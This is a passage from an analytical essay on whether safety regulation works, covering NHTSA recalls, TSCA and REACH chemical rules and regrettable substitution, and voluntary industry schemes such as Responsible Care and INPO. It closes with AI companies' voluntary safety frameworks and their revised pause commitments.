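The same courts were lenient with NHTSA on recalls, which require a company to repair vehicles it has already sold. The agency only had to show that more than a handful of safety-related parts had failed, even if nobody had been hurt. It gradually shifted towards recalls because it could win those cases in court. Recalls covered about 15 million vehicles from 1966 to 1970 and over 39 million from 1976 to 1980. NHTSA also began to crash-test new cars and rate them with up to five stars, and later relied on voluntary agreements and guidance, including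 guidance for automated driving.

Recalls can improve safety only to a limited extent. A 2008 government survey of 5,471 crashes attributed 130 of them, or 2.4 percent, to the condition of the vehicle, and some of those involved worn tyres or brakes rather than a manufacturing defect. Mashaw and Harfst see no solid evidence that the benefits of recalls match their cost, though they cite one statistical study in which recalling a model reduced its accidents by about 10 percent. If that is right, recalls help the owners of defective cars but don't address the causes of most road deaths.

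NHTSA returned to writing major rules after 2000, usually because Congress told it to. All eight it adopted between 2003 and 2013 largely required what carmakers were already doing, had promised to do or could do easily. The best example is electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a driver is about to lose control. When NHTSA issued its standard in 2007, 29 percent of 2006 models already had the system, and carmakers planned to reach 71 percent by 2011. About 98 percent of existing systems passed the agency's test. Nobody had much reason to sue over the standard, which required stability control in nearly all light vehicles by the 2012 models at an average cost of $58 per vehicle.

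NHTSA estimated that stability control in every light vehicle would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year. It credited 1,547 to 2,534 of these to the standard, for raising the share of new vehicles with stability control from 71 to 100 percent. This assumes that the share would have stayed at 71 percent without the standard. Mashaw and Harfst extended the earlier trend and found that the industry would probably have reached 100 percent between 2012 and 2015 anyway. If so, the standard protected buyers of only a few model years, though it could still have saved a few thousand lives. Those buyers were probably less wealthy than average, because new safety equipment tends to appear first in luxury cars.

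Cary Coglianese, a legal scholar, disputes the claim that NHTSA retreated from rulemaking. He told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that the agency had kept issuing many rules and that recalls did not rise after its court defeats. By his own count, though, final rule documents fell from 49 a year in 1967–1976 to 19 a year in the next decade. Mashaw and Harfst reply that the count is misleading because most of the documents required little. Of 59 standards that NHTSA reviewed in 2004, 50 had negligible or no demonstrated effect on a passenger car's cost or weight. This is good evidence that few rules forced new equipment, though a cheap rule can still save lives.

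It is harder to determine how many lives the standards saved. In 2004 NHTSA estimated that safety technology had saved 328,551 people between 1960 and 2002. It credited about 284,000 to equipment covered by its standards and the rest to voluntary improvements. The estimate used an unlikely scenario for comparison, in which cars kept their 1960 technology and nobody wore a seat belt. Carmakers had introduced all 18 of the relevant passenger-car technologies before a standard required them, and 14 were already in at least half of new cars when the standard took effect.

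NHTSA's own figures also show that much of the fall in deaths had causes other than safety technology. In 1960, 4.61 vehicle occupants died for every 100 million miles of travel, and by 2002 the rate was 1.25. NHTSA estimated that it would still have fallen to 2.18 without any of the safety technologies. So nearly three-quarters of the decline came from other factors, such as changes in roads, in behaviour and in who was driving.

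Those who credit the standards can cite the same numbers, since a rate of 2.18 instead of 1.25 would have meant 74 percent more occupant deaths in 2002. They can also question whether early installation was "voluntary". If engineers patent new equipment in the years before a deadline, companies may install it early because they expect a rule. That expectation can't explain all early installation, since Congress had told the agency to base its first standards on existing practice, but it makes Mashaw and Harfst's comparison somewhat too harsh.

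Seat belts saved more lives than any other equipment. In 2002 NHTSA credited belts with saving 14,570 lives and airbags with saving 2,473, although many older cars still had no airbags. The largest gains came when states required people to buckle up, but those laws would not have helped people in cars without belts.

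## Did chemical rules lead to safer chemicals or only to different ones?

Carmakers could meet the exhaust limits by adding a device, but a chemical company that has to stop selling a substance usually sells another instead. Often nobody knows whether the replacement is safer. If it proves just as harmful, chemists call the change a regrettable substitution. This section is about rules on which substances companies may sell. Separate rules and the industry's voluntary programme, Responsible Care, cover accidents and site safety at chemical plants.

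The two best-known laws of this kind are the US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 and the European Union's 2006 regulation on the Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals (REACH). They differ mainly in who has to produce the evidence. TSCA required the government to show that a chemical was risky, while REACH requires a company to supply data before selling a chemical.

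### Sixty-two thousand exemptions

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) after scientists had found polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a family of industrial oils, in fish, birds and people. The act ordered an end to PCB production. About 62,000 other substances already in commerce went onto an inventory, and companies could keep selling them without testing them. Anyone who wanted to make a substance not on the inventory had to notify the EPA 90 days ahead.

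The company had to include any safety data it already had in the notice, but it didn't have to generate new data. In 2005 Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, reported that only about 15 percent of notices included results from health or safety tests. For the rest, EPA chemists mostly estimated the dangers by comparing the chemical with similar molecules. The reviews were still a real check, since the agency had taken some action on about 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals it had reviewed.

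The EPA had much less power over the old chemicals. To require tests, it had to write a formal rule after finding either that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that companies made a lot of it and many people were exposed. For many untested chemicals, the agency therefore needed evidence of risk before it could order tests. By 2005 it had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000.

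Restricting a chemical was harder still, because the EPA had to choose the "least burdensome" remedy that would work. In 1989, after ten years of preparation, it banned most uses of asbestos. A federal court threw out most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not properly considered milder options. The EPA did not try to use this power to ban another existing chemical for about 25 years.

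An exemption for existing products can protect a hazardous one by making its rivals more expensive. Suppose a safer solvent would earn a company $2 million more than its old one, but the notice, the delay and any tests would cost $3 million. The company will keep selling the old solvent. If both solvents had to go through the same tests, the company would sell the safer one. The exemption also leaves buyers without data on the old solvent, so they can't tell that the new one is safer and may not pay the extra $2 million.

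Europe had a similar exemption before REACH. About 100,000 substances on the market by September 1981 could stay there, while a new substance needed tests once a company sold more than 10 kilograms of it a year. Over the next 25 years, European companies notified regulators of a few thousand new substances, far fewer than American companies did. The two systems counted differently, so the comparison is inexact, but we would expect such a gap if strict testing rules that apply only to new chemicals discourage companies from inventing them.

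Congress rewrote much of TSCA in 2016. The EPA now has to reach a decision on each new chemical before anyone may sell it, whereas under the old law a company could go ahead if the agency did nothing for 90 days. The agency can order tests without writing a rule first, and it must ignore cost when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. Congress also removed the "least burdensome" test. In 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the last type of asbestos that American companies still imported, 33 years after it lost in court.

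The reform also requires the EPA to keep at least 20 evaluations of high-priority existing chemicals under way, with about three years for each. At that minimum pace, evaluating all of the roughly 40,000 chemicals in active use would take 6,000 years. Most of them probably don't need a full evaluation, but the agency has to choose which ones do, often with little data. So the old chemicals have lost their legal protection, but the EPA has yet to review most of them.

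### No data, no market

REACH applies to both old and new chemicals. Ranger (2026), in *EU REACH regulation*, explains that any company making or importing a chemical has to find out its properties and enter them in a central database. The requirement starts at one tonne a year per company, and more tests are required at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Companies had to register their old chemicals in stages, ending in 2018. Because old chemicals need data too, safer new ones no longer have to compete with untested ones.

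REACH also has a list of "substances of very high concern", which can include chemicals that cause cancer or genetic mutations, harm reproduction, or last a long time in the environment and build up in living things. Companies must tell their customers about a listed substance and may later need permission for each use, but listing does not ban it. Separately, the EU can restrict a substance throughout its market.

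| Question | TSCA, as passed in 1976 | REACH |
|---|---|---|
| What triggered the standard? | PCBs and other industrial chemicals in wildlife and people | A backlog of older substances that nobody had tested properly |
| Who wrote it? | Congress | The European Parliament and national governments, from a Commission proposal |
| What form did it take? | Notice before sale for new chemicals, restrictions on a few old ones | Data before sale for old and new chemicals, restrictions on substances and groups |
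| Who checked compliance? | The EPA | An EU agency checks some of the registrations, and national authorities inspect companies |
| What did it do to the technology? | Protected old chemicals from competition | More new molecules in patents, with mixed evidence on whether they are safer |
| What did it do to safety? | Ended PCB production but restricted few other old chemicals | Cut the use of some hazardous substances, with substitutes that were sometimes as harmful |

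The last row is the hardest to fill in. To measure REACH's effect on health, a researcher would need to know how much of each chemical people would have absorbed without the regulation, and how the replacements affected them. Most of the statistical evidence therefore comes from patents.

### Counting molecules in patents

Chemical patents name the exact molecules they cover, so researchers can count those molecules. *Risk, Precaution, and Regulation in Chemical Search and Innovation* (Biggi, 2023) examines 3,120 families of European patents from 1978 to 2016, where a family is all the filings for one invention. Each family claimed at least one of 44 substances that were added to the list of very high concern between 2008 and 2011. Inventors filed about 30 percent of the families after the substance was listed. Biggi matched these with earlier patents that were similar in breadth, number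 of inventors and other features. The later patents named 39.8 percent more compounds, and 23 percent more compounds that no European patent had claimed before.

These results are weaker than they sound. Biggi did not match patents by filing year, so if chemists everywhere were listing more molecules over time, the comparison would show an increase even without REACH. The paper also reports that the first estimate is statistically significant, but the printed figures, 0.398 with a standard error of 15.825, would not be. Every patent in the sample still claims a hazardous substance from the list, so the study measures changes in patents that include these substances and can't show whether inventors abandoned them.

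A later article, *Steering responsible innovation* (Biggi, 2024), has a stronger design. It uses difference-in-differences, the method Rogers used for medical devices. Because substances joined the list in different years, patents on those not yet listed show what was happening without listing. Biggi found that after listing, patents became substantially more novel and the chemicals in them significantly less toxic. This is the best evidence that REACH steered chemists towards safer molecules. However, the article covers the same list and the same patent office as the earlier paper, so the two are not independent confirmation.

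Research on a different set of bans suggests the opposite. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty that took effect in 2004, banned or restricted twelve pollutants, including PCBs and the insecticide DDT, that persist for years and accumulate in animals. In *Rethinking Directed Technical Change*, Biggi, Giuliani and colleagues (2025) studied what chemists invented instead. They used a database that classifies molecules by structure and function to find 283 possible substitutes, then collected 21,305 families of patents, filed between 1965 and 2014, that used those substitutes.

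Software predicted each compound's toxicity from its structure. Biggi and colleagues called a patent family "regrettable" if it included at least one compound that was both persistent and highly toxic, and 3,943 families met this definition. They called another 11,624 families "safer" because they had none of the worst properties. The rest fell in between and were left out of the main analysis.

After 2004 the average number of regrettable families rose by 2.74 more than in a comparison group. Biggi and colleagues report this as a 150 percent increase over the earlier average of 1.83 a year. Year-by-year estimates show no such rise before the treaty. The increase was 401 percent for substitutes for the insecticide dieldrin but only 12 percent for dioxins and furans, which nobody makes on purpose.

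Biggi and colleagues conclude that the treaty did not steer invention towards safer alternatives and may have encouraged harmful ones. The study's design does not support the first half of that conclusion. The comparison group consists of safer patents from unrelated technical fields, chosen so that the treaty would not affect them. This leaves out more than 6,000 families of safer patents, many of them in the fields where companies were looking for replacements. If the treaty had doubled the number of safer substitutes as well as regrettable ones, the study would have found the same rise. Researchers would need to compare safer and regrettable patents within the same field to learn which way the treaty steered invention.

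The definition of a substitute is also very broad. More than 99 percent of the patents counted as substitutes for chlordane, a termite poison. The tyre maker Goodyear, which was probably not developing termite poisons, had the third-highest number of regrettable patents among the fifteen companies with the most patents.

Patent length is another problem, because a single bad compound makes a patent count as regrettable. If each compound has a 0.2 percent chance of being persistent and toxic, a patent with 70 compounds has a 13 percent chance of including one, and a patent with 98 has an 18 percent chance. Patents would therefore look more regrettable just by growing longer. Biggi and colleagues partly address this with a second test based on the share of bad compounds in each patent, which gave a similar result.

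The two sets of findings could both be true. The European list names substances chosen for their properties, and it keeps growing, so a company that replaces a listed chemical with a similar one can expect the new one to be listed later. The Stockholm Convention began with twelve chemicals and has since added more, but a company could reasonably guess that a similar molecule would stay off the treaty's list for years. This explanation fits the evidence, though no study has tested it directly.

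All of these studies rely on patents, which record inventions that companies may never make. Biggi explains that companies often hide the compound they want among hundreds of others in a patent, partly to claim rights over a wider range of chemicals. Patents don't show how much of a chemical companies sold or how much reached people's blood. They also miss the simplest kind of progress, which is to stop using a chemical. For example, a shop that emails its receipts no longer needs coated paper, but that change doesn't produce a chemical patent.

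### From bisphenol A to bisphenol S

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) to make hard, clear plastic and the linings of food cans, and for decades they also used it in the coating on till receipts. Chemists have known since the 1930s that it can imitate the hormone oestrogen. Parents became alarmed about BPA in baby bottles in the 2000s. The EU banned it from the bottles in 2011 and from almost all till receipts in 2020.

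Many makers of receipts switched from BPA to bisphenol S. The two molecules are nearly the same shape. Each has two identical rings joined by a short bridge, and they differ only in the bridge, which contains carbon in BPA and sulphur in bisphenol S. This similarity made bisphenol S attractive because it worked in the same coating with few changes to the machines. But the rings also allow BPA to act like oestrogen. Biggi and colleagues cite the switch as the typical regrettable substitution, since bisphenol S turned out to be as oestrogenic as BPA and as toxic to embryos. The EU put BPA on its list of substances of very high concern in 2017 and added bisphenol S in 2023.

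Biggi and colleagues offer two explanations for why companies make such choices. One is that chemists know their own family of molecules, and a factory built for one member can often make another. The other is that companies may comply with the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose. Both explanations seem to apply to bisphenols. A "BPA-free" label met the customer's demand exactly but did not identify what had replaced the BPA.

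### The gases that damaged the ozone layer

The usual counterexample is the replacement of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The treaty first required cuts in production and later a complete phase-out. Countries have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting gases it controls, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

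The Montreal Protocol named its gases one by one, as the Stockholm Convention did with its pollutants. But it also gave each gas a number, its ozone-depleting potential, which compares the damage from one tonne with the damage from a tonne of CFC-11. A country adds up its gases like this:

total = (tonnes of gas 1 × potential of gas 1) + (tonnes of gas 2 × potential of gas 2) + …

CFC-12 has an ozone depletion potential of 1, and HCFC-22, an early substitute, has one of 0.055. Replacing CFC-12 with the same mass of HCFC-22 therefore cuts the damage by about 95%. These figures made it clear that the substitute was much better but not harmless, and in 1992 governments agreed to phase out gases of that type too. Nobody had a comparable number for bisphenols when receipt makers switched from BPA to BPS.

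The ozone problem was easier in other ways. A few large companies made most of the CFCs, and they could expect to sell the replacements. Some customers didn't need a replacement. Electronics factories, for example, learned to clean circuit boards with water or to solder them in a way that needed no cleaning.

Even this success showed that a measure of one harm can rank substitutes well on that harm but miss another. HFC-134a, which replaced CFC-12 in fridges and car air conditioners, does not damage ozone but traps about 1,400 times as much heat as carbon dioxide over a century. CFC-12 traps nearly 11,000 times as much, so the change still helped the climate. In 2016, governments agreed to cut gases like HFC-134a as well, this time weighting each gas by its warming effect rather than its damage to ozone.

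### The revision that never came

The European Commission announced in 2020 that it would revise REACH, mainly to make it stricter. European Outdoor Group's *Projects & Resources* lists an allowance for the combined effect of several chemicals among the ideas under discussion. The Commission then shifted its priorities towards industrial competitiveness. In May 2025 one of its vice-presidents, Stéphane Séjourné, promised "fewer individual authorisations and more global restrictions", according to Agence Europe's *Revision of REACH regulation will be guided by “speeding up procedures”* (2025).

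The Commission's internal review board rejected a first draft in September 2025. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told the European Parliament that there would be no proposal. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) explains that the Commission will instead amend the law's technical annexes, which it can do without Parliament. The Commission no longer seems to be considering a duty to register polymers, which REACH exempts. It could still ask for more data on chemicals that companies sell in small amounts, so changes to the annexes may matter a good deal.

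The chemical industry mainly argues that European companies pay for tests and paperwork that many competitors avoid, and that a long revision would delay their investment. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* reports that two industry associations, Cefic and Germany's VCI, supported Roswall's decision. Importers of chemicals also have to register them, which weakens the argument about competitors, but checking every finished product from abroad is hard. *REACH revision abandoned* (2026), from the flame-retardant makers' association pinfa, notes that Roswall herself wanted better enforcement on imports.

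Campaigners reply that the industry got its way through better access. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, counted 93 meetings that Commission members held with industry and 14 with civil society. The difference is evidence of greater access, but not that the industry's arguments were wrong. Weizman (2026), in *Brussels prepares closed-door rewrite of EU chemical rules*, called the plan to bypass Parliament a power grab and a major win for the chemicals lobby.

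The patent studies support the campaigners a little, because they found more new compounds after regulation. But they did not measure costs, jobs or investment, and it would be hard to separate the effect of REACH on these from the European chemical industry's other troubles, such as high energy prices. As of early December 2026, the main text of REACH is unchanged, and restrictions continue under it. EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) counts 11 adopted since 2022 and 6 more in the final stages.

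### Naming a substance or naming a property

A rule that restricts a single substance is easy to understand and enforce, since a laboratory can test a receipt for BPA. But a company can comply by replacing only that substance, even with a similar one. A rule based on a property, such as persistence or toxicity, already covers any substitute that has it. However, someone has to measure the property, and the rule may restrict useful products that do little harm.

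"Forever chemicals", or PFAS, are the largest test of the two approaches. They contain carbon-fluorine bonds that hardly break down in nature. About 10,000 PFAS exist, and companies use more than 1,400 of them, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026). The auditors found that the principle of "no data, no market" has largely remained theoretical for PFAS, because EU law has not produced enough information to judge most of them.

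Restricting one PFAS takes the EU five years on average, and companies often replace it with another PFAS already on the market. At that pace, regulators would need fifty years to restrict ten similar substances one after another. In 2023, five countries therefore proposed restricting all PFAS at once, with exceptions for some uses. This would prevent companies from replacing one restricted PFAS with another, but it also requires regulators to consider ski wax, medical devices and semiconductors in the same procedure.

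Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* reports that an EU committee adopted its final opinion on the proposed restriction on 19 November 2026, almost five and a half years after the formal process began. According to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026), the committee supports a restriction, and legislation should follow in early 2027. The European Court of Auditors found that the EU has not started any other PFAS restriction since five countries proposed this one. The broad rule has taken about as long as a narrow one usually does, but it would cover thousands of substances. If it fails, the EU will have lost years in which it could have restricted the worst ones separately.

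The Commission has also narrowed its plans for the plastic PVC. Szombathy (2026), in *Updated REACH Restrictions Roadmap brings Regulatory Clarity for PVC in Europe*, reports that the latest plan replaced a broad entry for PVC and all its additives with specific groups of substances. Restricting a group can be a sensible compromise if its members cause harm in the same way.

The EU's 2024 rule on food packaging bans BPA by name, along with any other bisphenol that the EU has classified as harmful to hormones or reproduction, or as a cause of cancer or mutations. A manufacturer can still switch to a bisphenol that the EU hasn't yet classified this way.

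## Do voluntary standards work when nobody can punish a breach?

TSCA and REACH govern which chemicals a company may sell, but they do little to stop a plant from leaking or exploding. In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry later adopted its own safety standard, called Responsible Care. American nuclear utilities had already founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) for a similar purpose, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. No law required either scheme. Most people who compare the two think INPO made its industry safer and Responsible Care did much less, although there is better statistical evidence about the effects of Responsible Care than about those of INPO.

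### Why competitors police each other, and why they don't

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Only people who lived near a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so Bhopal hurt well-run firms too. Nuclear utilities had even more to fear, because another accident could have closed every reactor in the country. The chief executive of Detroit Edison told his peers that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Rees built *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known study of INPO, around this idea.

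A shared reputation gives each firm a reason to care about the worst one. It also gives each firm a reason to free-ride, which means joining the scheme, enjoying the better reputation and leaving the expensive work to others. Suppose a safety measure costs a firm c and improves the whole industry's reputation by an amount worth B. A firm with a share s of the industry gains only sB. If there is also a chance q that someone catches the firm skipping the measure, and being caught costs it F, the firm has a financial reason to act when:

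sB + qF > c

Suppose a safety measure costs $1 million and is worth $20 million to the industry. A company with 10 percent of the industry gains $2 million and will pay for the measure without any threat, but a company with 1 percent gains only $200,000 and won't. The small company will also pay if skipping the measure carries an even chance of losing $2 million, because avoiding that expected loss adds $1 million to its gain.

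Responsible Care's membership fits this account. King and Lenox found that companies were more likely to join if they were larger, depended more on chemicals, or had names that business students recognised. A bad reputation would have hurt these companies most. But companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were also more likely to join, and they had the most to gain from looking respectable.

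### A velvet glove

The US chemical manufacturers' association made its Responsible Care program a condition of membership in 1989. The program's six codes contained over 100 management practices, covering pollution, process safety, workers' health, transport, customers and the surrounding community. The codes did not specify a level of performance. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could satisfy by using less office paper.

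Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but King and Lenox found that it never had. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was cautious partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish each other.

Oversight became stricter over the next decade. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, explains that at first only a consultant knew how each company was doing, and nobody had a deadline. From 1994 a company could ask a team of industry managers and selected outsiders to check its management systems. The company owned the team's report and decided who saw it. In 1996 the association set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving its Responsible Care committee the names of companies that were behind. Some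 reportedly resigned rather than do more. By July 2000 about half the members had had the optional check. It confirmed that a company had a plan for, say, a chemical spill on the road, but not that the plan worked.

Chemical distributors ended up with a stricter code than the manufacturers. Under Responsible Care, manufacturers were supposed to check the firms that handled their products, and distributors grew tired of a different audit from every supplier. In 1998 their own association required on-site audits by an outside company, and it expelled nine members that refused. The threat of expulsion gave members some reason to comply, because a distributor that lost its membership also risked losing suppliers. Nash knew of no study of whether this reduced accidents or pollution.

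### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of emissions that large American plants must report to the EPA. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, based on the smallest spill that a company must report as an emergency. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then compared each plant's weighted emissions with the level they would expect for its size and branch of the industry.

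The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved more slowly than non-members. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members improved no faster than they had before the programme.

This comparison could mislead because firms chose whether to join, and those with problems that were hard to fix may have joined for help. King and Lenox tried to remove such differences by comparing each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. The estimated effect was still negative but no longer statistically significant, and the test was weak because few firms had changed status. Neither comparison found any benefit from Responsible Care, though the second does not show that the program made pollution worse.

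Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt more directly with the fact that firms choose whether to join. They looked for factors that made a firm more likely to join but didn't directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would put its Louisiana plant in the programme too, but that pressure would not by itself reduce pollution in Louisiana. This reasoning fails if Dow learns a cleaner method in New Jersey and copies it in Louisiana. Their statistical checks found no sign of this problem but can't rule it out.

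The study's sample covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. A simple comparison showed members emitting roughly 20 percent more weighted air pollution per employee. After the correction, the gap shrank to between 3 and 5 percent and could have been due to chance, so most of the original gap came from which firms joined. The likely range for the programme's effect ran from a 2 percent cut to a 12 percent increase. In the final version, published in 2013 with 3,278 plants, membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. The estimate is not very precise, given how much it changed between versions, but no version found that members cut pollution more than similar firms did.

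### Did members have fewer accidents?

The results for accidents look very different. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, applied a similar method to 2,963 plants over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, or 69 percent. When they matched each member with similar non-members, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. If both estimates use the same baseline accident rate, the second is a reduction of about 15 percent. Even the smaller reduction would be worthwhile, since they valued the avoided losses at $180 million a year.

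A programme could plausibly reduce accidents without reducing pollution. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and appears on the news, so the company has reasons to prevent one even if nobody checks on it. The company may mainly need to learn how, and Responsible Care held thousands of meetings where members could compare methods. Routine emissions do the polluter much less harm. No study has tested this explanation directly, and the size of the benefit is very uncertain, given the gap between 15 and 69 percent.

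The programme made outside certification compulsory in 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared members with non-members at 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that auditors would have fixed the programme.

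Responsible Care did protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one company harmed other chemical companies more after a major industry crisis, and less after the programme began. This was good for members but may have weakened the programme, because companies have less reason to make a careless competitor improve if its accidents no longer hurt them much.

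### The rules that followed

The government also regulated plant safety. In 1986 Congress required companies to tell local communities about dangerous chemicals and to report their emissions, which created the inventory that King and Lenox later used. In October 1989, the month the association adopted Responsible Care, an explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers. The next year Congress ordered two agencies to write rules on chemical accidents.

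The Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued its process-safety standard in 1992. It requires a company that holds large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals to analyse how each process could fail, train its workers, review changes to equipment, investigate near misses and audit itself every three years. In 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule to protect people outside the plant. It also requires a company to work out its worst possible release. Europe had passed its first law of this kind in 1982, after a cloud of dioxin escaped from a factory near Seveso, Italy.

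These are management-based standards, much like Responsible Care's code on process safety, but a government inspector can fine a company that ignores them. They have not ended serious accidents. In 2005 an explosion killed 15 people at BP's refinery in Texas City, which the American rules covered. In 2013 another explosion killed 15 at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, where neither agency had listed the chemical that exploded.

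### Inspectors who run reactors

INPO relies on inspection far more than Responsible Care did. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO's system when it looked for models the oil industry could copy after its 2010 disaster. At the time, a team of about 20 people visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from other utilities. They spent two weeks studying data and two weeks at the plant, where they also watched operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, and it paid enough to compete with the utilities for engineers.

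Each site received a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) reports that one of them called this "management by embarrassment".

Low grades also cost utilities money, because their mutual insurer could see the grades and charged better plants lower premiums. The insurer would probably have stopped covering a utility that left INPO, though none ever did. British boiler insurers had combined inspection and insurance in a similar way a century earlier. INPO also met four times a year with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can order a plant to close, and told it about serious problems at particular plants.

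INPO needed the NRC's backing at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems, including employees asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, kept resisting despite repeated inspections and letters. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down, and a panel of industry executives convened by INPO condemned the company's plan to reopen it. Several top managers lost their jobs in 1988. INPO had spent more than three years on the problem and could not close the plant itself, though people in the industry remember the episode as proof of its power.

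INPO also keeps its findings secret. At first it sent its reports to the whole industry, and its inspectors softened their language to avoid embarrassing the utilities that paid them. It later gave each report only to the plant's owner, and its chief executive said discussions then became more candid. Secrecy may well have improved the inspections, but it keeps outsiders from checking whether the grades are fair. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised INPO for inspecting some plants too gently and for depending on industry money.

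### How good is the evidence for INPO?

Much of INPO's reputation comes from people who worked with it, but operating records give some independent support. American reactors produced less than half of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and about 91 percent in 2010. A statistical study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, cited by Taylor and Wolak, found that the risk of an unplanned shutdown fell after Three Mile Island, and fell most at the plants where it had been highest. We would expect this pattern if INPO was putting pressure on the worst performers, though the worst plants also had the most room to improve.

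Several other changes could explain the same records. The NRC changed its own oversight after the accident. Experienced companies took over more plants, and the number of operators fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by 2012. Regulators and new electricity markets also began to reward owners for keeping their reactors running. Every utility joined INPO at about the same time, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. Researchers used that kind of comparison to find that Responsible Care had failed to cut pollution.

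The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. About 100 reactors running for 30 years without a meltdown makes 3,000 reactor-years. From that record, we can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate was below about one meltdown in 1,000 reactor-years, and a rate that high would mean one a decade in a fleet that size. There was also a near miss in 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Years of inspections by INPO and the NRC had not caught the damage.

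INPO probably did help, because it had the means to affect behaviour and the worst plants improved most, but how much of the improvement it caused is unknown. It also worked under unusual conditions. With only 26 utilities, each had a large share of the common reputation. Most had long been regional monopolies with regulated prices, so they lost little by teaching each other. In the inequality, s was large, frequent inspections raised q, and the insurer and the NRC raised F. All three were lower for a typical chemical company.

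The National Commission found that voluntary schemes did badly when they replaced a regulator instead of supplementing one. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The agency's chairman ended it in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities persuaded the EPA to accept a voluntary plan for storing coal ash, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee released more than a billion gallons of it. The National Commission chose these cases because they had failed, so they show that voluntary schemes can go badly wrong but not how often they do.

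### What AI companies have promised

AI companies began writing voluntary safety frameworks before any comparable disaster. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Each framework lists dangerous abilities that a model might acquire, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, along with how the company will test for them and what protections it will add if it finds one. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set limits on severe risks and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits.

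The Seoul promises had no penalties. A company's board or staff could object to a breach, and a journalist could report one, but no outsider could order the company to stop. California now requires the largest developers to publish a framework and can fine them for breaking it. But each company still writes its own framework, so one that finds a promise too expensive can change it instead of breaking it.

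In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to allow it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. These conditions may prevent a hasty change, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

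Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its original framework had committed it to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, whatever other companies did. The revised version dropped this unilateral commitment. Anthropic argued that if only the careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks.

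This is the free-rider problem as seen by a firm that doesn't want to be the only one to pause. The argument has some force, because a pause by one company protects the public only from that company's models, and the company may lose the money and influence it needs to promote safety elsewhere. But every leading developer can make the same argument at any time, and if they all accept it, none of them will ever pause. A unilateral commitment was valuable because it did not depend on what competitors did.

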